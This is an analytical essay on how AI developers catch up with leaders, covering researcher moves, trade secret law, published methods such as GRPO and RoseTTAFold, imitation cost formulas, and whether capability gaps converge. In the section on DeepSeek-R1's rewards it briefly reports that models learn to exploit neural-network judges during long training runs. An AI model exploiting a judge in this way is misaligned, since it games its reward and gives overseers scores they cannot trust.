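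If the rule holds in AI, researchers should share fixes for common training problems and keep quiet about anything that might put their company ahead. AI companies release new models every few months, which resembles constantly competing for contracts, so they should keep more knowledge secret than steel companies do. The rule also favours companies near the frontier, because others gain little by helping a follower that has nothing to offer in return. Von Hippel suggested that companies might form clubs, for example by trading knowledge with domestic competitors and excluding foreign ones.

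But individual employees don't always act in their company's interests. One steel company earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other small mill could roll a particular shape. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Engineers may also help people at other companies to improve their own chances of getting a job there. AI researchers have the same motive, and their employers' rivals pay far more.

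Mansfield's surveys found that rivals learned about new products and processes within about a year. Von Hippel's findings suggest that some of these apparent leaks may have been trades. If so, innovators would have lost less than Mansfield thought, because they got something in return, but each company's lead would still have shrunk.

### Moves between AI companies

Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 Transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Days later, John Jumper announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins.

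Shazeer had left Google before, in 2021, because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped develop, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). He then co-founded Character.AI. Google later spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back, and he stayed for less than two years.

Anthropic has attracted people from most of its rivals. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists among them Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two leading authors of AlphaFold 3 who had also worked on Gemini, followed Jumper there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission.

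Small companies have trouble keeping people too. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded, lost four co-founders in a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced her departure on 27 July 2026, saying she was exhausted. Two days later, reports said she had joined OpenAI to lead its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

Meta has made the most expensive attempt to catch up by hiring. It spent heavily on a team of prominent researchers in 2025, and on 7 April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the results remained to be seen. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which was two months behind the leaders on the ECI. In July, however, Meta was only level with Z.ai on the Artificial Analysis index. A chip shortage can't easily explain this, because Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic. The hiring may have stopped Meta from falling further behind,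 but it didn't put Meta in the lead.

Anthropic is the best example of departing staff building a successful rival to their former employer. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by April 2026 it had probably overtaken OpenAI. Its founders could not have brought that lead with them, because most of the methods behind a 2026 model didn't exist when they left. They brought enough experience to start near the frontier, but they still needed five years and a great deal of money and compute to get ahead. Thinking Machines' founders had similar experience, which suggests that experience alone isn't enough.

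### Whom the moves favour

The leading labs can spend more on researchers. The $2.7 billion that Google spent to get Shazeer back is more than seven times what Z.ai and MiniMax together spent on research compute in about a year. For junior researchers, Epoch AI puts salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

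Compute also attracts researchers. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 describes professors who left American universities in 2026 for Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly because universities can't afford enough chips for leading research. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects that most colleagues who took academic leave won't return. Professors usually publish their work, so followers lose a free source of ideas when a leader hires one.

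A follower can gain knowledge from staff moves even if it loses more people to the leader than it hires, so counting the moves in each direction can be misleading. Ten researchers who join the leader may tell it little about AI that it didn't know, while one who joins the follower can describe months of work the follower hasn't done yet. The leader also keeps the knowledge that person shares. Epoch AI point out that researchers do move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

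A follower gains less from hiring a leader's researchers if it lacks chips or other good researchers. A leader may also slow a follower down by hiring its best people, even if it learns nothing from them.

Many American developers have offices in or near San Francisco, where researchers can change companies without moving house and meet people from rival ones socially. Hiring and conversation therefore probably help American companies catch up with each other sooner and more than they help developers in China, who have to rely more on outputs, papers and spying. This fits the way American developers overtake each other, although the lags don't show how much job moves contributed.

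### What the law can prevent

An AI company in California can't use a non-compete to stop a researcher from joining a rival. But it can sue over stolen trade secrets, and companies have won large sums this way. In *Waymo v. Uber*, Google's self-driving car company accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to start a business that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In *United States v. Ding*, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems.

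Copied files were central to both cases, but a researcher who remembers which experiments failed leaves no download records. A former employer would struggle to prove that something the researcher said helped a rival avoid a mistake. Some American courts have accepted the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a judge can block an employee from taking a new job because they couldn't help using what they know. Gilson warned that this could turn trade secret law into a non-compete that the employee never signed.

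British employers can delay an employee's move to another company by putting them on garden leave, which keeps them on the payroll during a notice period but bars them from working or starting a new job. British courts can also enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable and goes no further than the employer needs to protect its business.

Six months of garden leave would cost about $175,000 in pay at the junior salary Epoch AI gives for OpenAI and Anthropic. That is much less than companies offer to hire well-known researchers. The employer probably loses more by going without a good researcher's work for half a year, and the forced break may deter people who could work in California instead.

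Garden leave can be worth paying for because AI knowledge goes out of date quickly. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, then after six months the former employer's latest methods will be about 1.7 times as efficient as those the researcher knows. By then, a company that was six months behind may have independently discovered much of what the researcher knows. General judgement and practical skill last longer, so garden leave protects a particular recipe better than a company's overall expertise. It also doesn't stop the researcher's colleagues in San Francisco from sharing what they know with friends.

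## What published research and news of a breakthrough give away

Companies also reveal a good deal to their rivals when they publish papers, release model weights and announce results. A follower can use all of this without hiring anyone.

### What each kind of disclosure saves

| What the leader discloses | What a follower learns | What it still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Only that something works | the goal is reachable, and how good the result is | the method, the data and the settings |
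| A report without key details | the main ingredients | how to combine them, and the settings |
| Open weights | the finished model's exact design, and a model it can use | the training data and the alternatives that failed |
| A full paper | the method, many settings and perhaps some failures | practical skill, and any data or code the company kept back |

A bare announcement gives away the least, but it can change what a follower is willing to try. Suppose a research project costs $20 million and success would be worth $100 million. A company that sees a 10% chance of success expects a return of $10 million, so it doesn't start. Then a rival announces that it has succeeded. The company still doesn't know how, but it now knows that a method exists and might put its own chance at 50%. The expected return rises to $50 million, so the project is worth starting.

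A report that names the main ingredients of a method also narrows the search for followers. How much it narrows the search depends on whether each ingredient works without the others. Suppose a method involves five choices with four plausible options each. If a follower can test each choice on its own, it needs at most 20 experiments, and a report that reveals three of the choices cuts this to 8. But if the method works only when all five choices are right, there are 1,024 combinations to try, and the same report cuts them to 16.

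With open weights, a follower can skip much of the search, because it has the finished model. It can also read the design from the files. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, for example, worked out details of one new model's design from its released configuration and code. But the files show only what the developer chose, so an outsider can't tell how much each choice helped.

### How RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold 2

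Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won easily in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second, with an overall score of 92.1 to AlphaFold 2's 244.0, according to the review article *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

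DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference in late 2020 but did not publish the method until the following July. In the meantime Baker's group tried to match it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list what they knew from the conference:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the sequences of related proteins and not from statistics calculated from them.
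- It used attention to relate distant parts of the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances within the protein.
- It then refined the positions of the atoms in three dimensions.
- DeepMind trained all these parts together, using the errors in the final shape.

Baek and colleagues didn't know how DeepMind had connected the parts, so they tried many designs. A network with one track for sequences and another for distances did considerably better than their previous method. They then added a third track for positions in space, so that all three could exchange information throughout. AlphaFold 2 worked on positions only after it had finished with sequences and distances, so the three-track design was partly their own invention. They called it RoseTTAFold.

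RoseTTAFold's developers produced it less than seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2. On a score of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold got 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 got 90.2%, according to figures Epoch AI read from a chart. RoseTTAFold was therefore still about twice as far from a perfect match.

It is doubtful that RoseTTAFold took less compute to train than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. Baker's group trained RoseTTAFold on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, and Epoch AI's estimate fits the ordinary 16-bit speed of those chips. The chips also have matrix units that are about four times as fast. If the group used them at the same efficiency, RoseTTAFold took nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's estimates don't include the experiments that came before.

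Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the remaining gap in accuracy. Their chips had too little memory for bigger models, and DeepMind might have used a better design or a better measure of error in training. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one chip. This last clue was at least partly misleading, because Jumper and colleagues later found that they could stop averaging over repeated runs, which made predictions eight times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

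DeepMind's paper revealed other techniques that probably mattered more. For example, the company had used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict about 350,000 structures, then trained the final version partly on the most confident predictions. Jumper and colleagues say this improved accuracy considerably. They also found, by removing individual components, that many of them contributed. The conference talk gave Baker's group enough to get close, but some of the remaining accuracy came from details that DeepMind hadn't disclosed.

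### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed less about o1 than DeepMind had about AlphaFold 2. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, said that OpenAI had used large-scale RL to teach the model to reason step by step, and that o1 kept improving with more RL and more time to think. o1 scored 74% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few sample reasoning traces but hid the rest from users, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

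OpenAI did not reveal o1's RL algorithm, its training problems, how it rewarded answers or the size of the model. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, Nathan Lambert searched the announcement for clues and called some of its paragraphs "somewhat generic". Followers knew that RL on reasoning traces worked and was worth a large investment, but they had to figure out how to do it themselves.

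DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just over four months later. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO avoids having to train that network.

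DeepSeek also had to find out what to reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, simple rules were enough for reasoning problems, with a program checking whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. The company did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs. R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, improved sharply when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer about 8,200 steps into training. The full run lasted 10,400 steps, in which the model made about 5.3 million attempts. OpenAI's statement that more RL kept helping was a good reason to persist for that long.

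Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training took relatively little compute. If those assumptions are right, nearly all of the difference comes from pretraining the two base models, before either company taught its model to reason. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much DeepSeek saved by copying the reasoning method. To work that out, we would need to know what each company spent on RL and on the experiments behind it, including the ones that failed.

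Anthropic may have been much faster. Epoch AI's essay repeats a rumour, which its author finds plausible, that the company reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, the early version was probably a small demonstration rather than a finished product.

DeepSeek then made the method much easier for everyone else to copy by releasing R1's weights and publishing the GRPO formula, the rewards and many of the settings. Guo, Yang and colleagues later published the work in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A developer starting in 2025 could use a working recipe, as the Olmo 3 team did when it based its own RL on GRPO.

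### How much leading companies still publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out. By 2024 the company was also hiding its models' reasoning traces, and in 2026 Anthropic cut material from METR's assessment because it might help other developers. The leading American companies still publish research, but they disclose much less about how they train their best models. Counting their papers would not reveal this change, because a company can publish dozens on safety or applications and none on its training recipe.

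Chinese developers have published more about their methods. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a way to prevent sudden jumps in error during pretraining, which can ruin an expensive run. Moonshot trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jumps. A follower that reads the report could avoid a failed full-scale run, which would cost far more than most small experiments.

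Companies change their minds about open weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026 Meta was keeping the weights of its best new model private, though it planned to "eventually" offer open versions. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Baidu moved from closed to open weights with ERNIE 4.5, after DeepSeek's success with R1.

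Followers therefore depend on decisions that a few companies could reverse. For now, anyone with enough chips to run the best open-weight models can start only months behind the frontier. If the developers of those models all stopped releasing weights, the strongest followers would lose little, since they would still have their own models, but newcomers would lose their starting point and fall much further behind.

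### What American developers take from Chinese ones

Leaders read their followers' papers too. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek has published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. A model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier word so that it can refer back to that word, and DeepSeek's method compresses these numbers. A leader can apply ideas like these to larger models than DeepSeek can afford to train.

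American developers also use Chinese models directly. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each word. Thinking Machines says this part of the design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". But it designed the attention differently, and found in its own tests that a less common way of encoding word positions worked better than the usual one.

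Thinking Machines itself pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to prepare it for RL. The company says this fine-tuning was only the start of the final phase of training and used a small fraction of the compute. Most of the compute went to RL, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the fine-tuning in the final phase, which could give the impression that Kimi's outputs finished the model.

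The table shows some of the scores that Thinking Machines published, in per cent.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 29.7 | 29.4 | 35.9 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 77.6 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming agents) | 63.8 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 84.6 |
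| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 74.1 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on the first three tests and clearly beat it on the two that involve agents and tools. But Moonshot had released the better Kimi K2.6 three months earlier, and Inkling was far behind Claude Fable 5. Thinking Machines says that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, open or closed, and sells it as a base for customers to adapt. With open models to learn from, a new company got close to other open models on its first major training run, but not to the frontier.

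Even a company that gives away a finished model may withhold the details of its training data. Anyone who wants to copy Inkling in turn will find its weights and design, but little about the data. Thinking Machines published a model card, a document describing the model, alongside the weights, but it mentions only public sources, third-party material and artificial data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a separate company statement about the training data that is just as vague.

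### Copying, rediscovery or a late announcement

A follower that replicates a result quickly may have learned little from the leader, because it may already have been close to the same discovery. Baker's group reached RoseTTAFold's accuracy seven months after the conference talk on AlphaFold 2. If the group would have needed three years without hearing about AlphaFold 2, the talk saved it about two and a half years, but if it would have needed only seven months anyway, the talk saved it no time.

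Baker's group was unusually well placed. It already had the second-best method, and many of the ingredients were public. Researchers elsewhere had published a network suitable for refining positions in space, and others were applying attention to protein sequences. But nobody else had combined these ideas successfully by the summer of 2020, when AlphaFold 2 beat every other entry by a wide margin. Baek and colleagues say that DeepMind's results prompted their work and that they built on the five features from the conference. Copying is therefore the better explanation, although only an expert group could have done it so quickly.

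The case for independent discovery is stronger for R1. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and had used it to make a model better at mathematics. It released a preview of a reasoning model online in November, only ten weeks after the announcement, which would have been hard for a company starting from nothing. DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's announcement how far the approach could go, and committed more compute as a result, but it already had much of the method. The rumour about Anthropic, if true, suggests that Anthropic too had been working on the idea beforehand, or had heard about it from OpenAI's staff.

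The design of a copy can help separate the two explanations. If a follower's model shares arbitrary details with the leader's, the follower probably had access to them. A different design suggests that the follower knew only the general idea, and RoseTTAFold's third track is a difference of this kind. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for R1, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's design.

As with release dates, a leader's delay in announcing a discovery makes the measured lag too short. AlphaFold 2 made its contest predictions between May and July 2020, and Baker's group published its first account of RoseTTAFold in June 2021. DeepMind was therefore about a year ahead, rather than the seven months measured from its announcement. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. If OpenAI had a model that good three months before the announcement,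 R1's lag was more than seven months rather than just over four.

The time from announcement to replication shows how quickly a follower can act on news, and in both cases it was a few months. The leader has the ability to itself for longer, from discovery until replication, and partly controls how long that lasts.

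## Whether copying stays cheap as models grow

A paper, a former employee or a set of model outputs can save a follower part of the work. Whether copying stays cheap depends on what share of the total cost this saves and whether the remaining cost is growing.

### Adding up a follower's bill

A leader's spending on a new model goes mostly on experiments, data and the final training run. A follower pays some fraction of each, and also needs staff who can use what they learn. The imitation cost ratio is the sum of these parts:

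ratio = E(1 − x) + D(1 − y) + F/cᵗ + S

E, D and F are the shares of the leader's spending that went to experiments, data and the final run, and they add up to 1. Copying saves a fraction x of the experiments and a fraction y of the data. The final run for a given capability gets cheaper by a factor of c each year, and t is the follower's lag in years. S is the cost of the follower's skilled staff as a share of the leader's spending.

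The table uses invented numbers for illustration: E = 0.70, D = 0.20, F = 0.10, S = 0.05 and c = 10. The saved shares rise with the lag because more of the leader's knowledge leaks out over time.

| | 3 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments saved (x) | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Data saved (y) | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of experiments | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
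| Cost of data | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Cost of final run | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cost of skill | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation cost ratio | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The ratio depends far more on the share of experiments that copying saves than on the final run. At 12 months, changing c from 10 to 2 raises the ratio only from 0.44 to 0.48. If copying saved 90% of the experiments, the ratio would be 0.23. If it saved 30%, the ratio would be 0.65, which happens to be Mansfield's average for manufactured products.

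### What the spending data suggest

The share for the final run has the best evidence. Denain and Wu found that it ranges from about a tenth of research compute spending at OpenAI to nearly a quarter at MiniMax, with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) close to OpenAI. They estimated the compute behind each company's released models, priced it at about $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and compared it with the company's research spending over a period shifted one quarter earlier.

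By the same figures, for every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If OpenAI's figure is what it costs to work everything out alone, Z.ai avoided about a quarter of that research and MiniMax nearly two thirds. Both still spent several times as much on other research as on final runs.

MiniMax's apparent saving may come from a single product. Its video model Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs, and estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the company's video research. The comparison also overstates the followers' saving if OpenAI did more long-term research unrelated to its released models. A saving of about a quarter is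 therefore a better guess for these two companies than the 60% in the example.

But the formula appears to leave out a saving. OpenAI's research compute bill was 23 times Z.ai's, but both companies spent similar shares of their bills on final runs, so spending on experiments seems to fall with the cost of the final run. If the remaining experiments also became ten times cheaper after a year, the ratio at 12 months would fall from 0.44 to 0.19. Under the same assumption, it would be 0.21 if copying saved only a quarter of the experiments.

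How fast compute needs fall then matters a great deal. With a quarter of the experiments saved, the ratio at 12 months would be 0.46 if compute needs halved each year and 0.16 if they fell fiftyfold. Some experiments have to be large whatever the follower is trying to build, so the true ratio probably lies between those given by the two versions of the formula.

### The skill to use what leaks

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term "absorptive capacity" in 1990, argued that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognise, understand and apply what outsiders have found. It gets much of that knowledge by doing research. A follower that stopped experimenting to save money would gradually lose the ability to use leaks, so x can't get close to 100%. David Baker's group could use a conference talk on AlphaFold 2 because it already had the second-best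 method.

This costs little by a leader's standards. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $72 million on all its staff in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $48 million in the first nine months. At those rates, a year's payroll would be about 3.5% and 1.6% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. The 5% in the example is a little high, and the share will shrink if leaders' compute bills grow faster than followers' payrolls.

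Hiring people who have trained a frontier model is a bigger obstacle than money. A follower without them may pay for experiments that a better team would have known to skip.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A small follower may also gain less from a method than the leader does, even if it knows exactly how the method works. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced a small Transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the Transformer itself, improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted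 by multiplying the separate gains.

They then compared Transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A developer with 30 times the compute therefore got about four times the benefit from the same published idea.

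Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. Both changes help large runs more than small ones, for which the researchers estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold over those years.

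Scale dependence also means that finding better algorithms takes more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it 1,000-fold at 10²⁵. Small tests alone would not show its full value, so a developer has to try it at many scales. The leader has to run those tests, but a follower that learns the result can skip the largest ones. A leak about such a method therefore saves more compute than a leak about a method that works equally well at any scale. The follower still needs a lot of compute to get the full benefit.

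Many useful methods don't need large tests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Followers can keep up with the half that needs little compute through their own research, but they will depend more and more on leaks for the rest.

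The evidence for scale dependence is at most suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They didn't run experiments on data, and their study stops in 2023. Epoch AI point out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. A follower can sometimes copy better data by training on the leader's outputs.

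### Tasks a follower has to build

Data for RL is harder to copy than text. An RL environment contains a task, the software the model works in and a way to check the result. A leader's outputs may show how its model solved a task, but they don't include the checker or the thousands of other tasks the model practised on. A follower that gets the leader's model to write new tasks still has to check them.

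These environments account for a growing share of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, according to Epoch AI. Suppose data rises from 20% to 40% of the leader's spending in the example, experiments fall to 50%, and copying saves only 20% of the data cost. The ratio at 12 months would then rise from 0.44 to 0.58, even though the follower still saves the same share of the cost of experiments.

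Agent skills may also be harder to learn from outputs than skill at answering questions. A solution to a mathematics problem is complete in itself, but a record of an agent repairing a large program shows only one way to do the repair. It doesn't show what the agent would have done if a test had failed differently, and the follower's model will make different mistakes. So the follower has to let its model practise, which requires environments and compute. MiniMax evidently thought such records were worth collecting, but nobody has measured how much of an agent's skill a model can learn from them.

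Followers can reduce some of this work by starting from published RL algorithms, open training data and open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. These help most with skills that have been around long enough for someone to release a good recipe for training them.

### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

Estimates of how fast compute needs fall each year vary widely. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put the gain at three to four times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

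The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year, which also takes other studies into account, is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

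The higher figures are more relevant to a follower because they include everything it can use, such as better post-training and other models' outputs. But they rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests. They also include savings that depend on someone else having already trained a stronger model, so compute needs would probably fall more slowly if leaders cut followers off from their outputs. In either case, hardware improvements lower costs further, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year.

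Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why better efficiency need not help followers catch up. It has an access effect, because more developers can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, because each developer gets more from the same money. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone could afford it by then, but a company with $1,000 to spend could also build something much better.

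Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $100 million, and costs fall tenfold a year. After a year, the follower can match the leader's original model. But the leader's next $1 billion now buys what would have cost $10 billion a year earlier, so the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower. If the leader has also tripled its spending, it has 30 times as much, and the follower is further from the frontier even though the old capability has become cheap to copy.

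Pilz and colleagues first assume that every developer benefits equally from new methods, then relax the assumption. Leaders often find improvements first and have become reluctant to publish them. Companies such as Google also design their own chips, which they probably get for less than outsiders pay. In both cases, the leader gets the performance effect before anyone else gets the access effect.

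### Whether extra compute stops mattering

The performance effect is worth less if there is little left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so better methods can no longer give a leader much of an advantage there. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen with language models. They use a standard formula for the error a model makes when predicting text:

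loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. As C grows, multiplying it again by the same factor removes less of the remaining error.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader with a "meek" developer. Both start with a training budget of $1,000, and both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold and methods 2.8-fold a year. The meek developer's budget stays fixed, while the leader's grows nearly 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years, the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to about 0.09.

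This only describes prediction of a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for RL, where a model can learn things that aren't in the text. A small difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability, especially when models compete directly. When they checked real models, the gap between the best models and those in a fixed price range narrowed quickly, but a rough comparison by model size suggested that the gap from training was steady or growing.

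*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by most of the same researchers, shows that the answer depends on the measure of ability. It considers two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. It calls a measure meek if the gap between their scores eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty if a gap remains. The paper proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek. Under a mild condition, a measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute.

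The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. With the exponent in the formula above, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose the leader always has that much more compute than the follower, and so makes half as many mistakes per step. If every step of a task has to succeed, the longest task a model completes half the time is log(0.5) / log(success rate per step) steps long.

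| Success per step: follower | Success per step: leader | Difference | Longest task: follower | Longest task: leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 34 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 346 steps | 693 steps |

On a benchmark of single steps, the follower seems to have caught up by the last row, but a customer who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible would see the leader's advantage grow from 4 steps to nearly 350. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about two software engineers. The one who checks the agent's work every few hours will eventually find a cheap model good enough, while the one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the best model.

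Convergence may also come too late to matter. Fogelson and colleagues stress that even on a meek measure the gap usually widens before it closes. Their argument also assumes that some progress reaches everyone, so better secrecy would delay convergence. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to expect cheap copies of abilities with a natural ceiling, such as answering a fixed set of exam questions, but a much weaker reason to expect followers to match the leader's best agents.

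### When the bill outgrows the budget

For capabilities a year or more old, the ratio of a follower's cost to the leader's is probably low and still falling. For the newest agent skills it is higher, and it may rise as RL environments take up more of the budget. Even if the ratio stays constant, the follower's spending rises with the leader's. At a ratio of 0.2, if the leader's spending on a generation of models rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, the follower's rises from $1 billion to $3 billion.

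Leaders' compute bills are growing about that fast. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in all of 2025, counting both research and serving customers. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has also committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely can't cancel.

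The smaller followers have far less money. Epoch AI's figures, in millions of dollars, cover different periods because the companies published different accounts:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |

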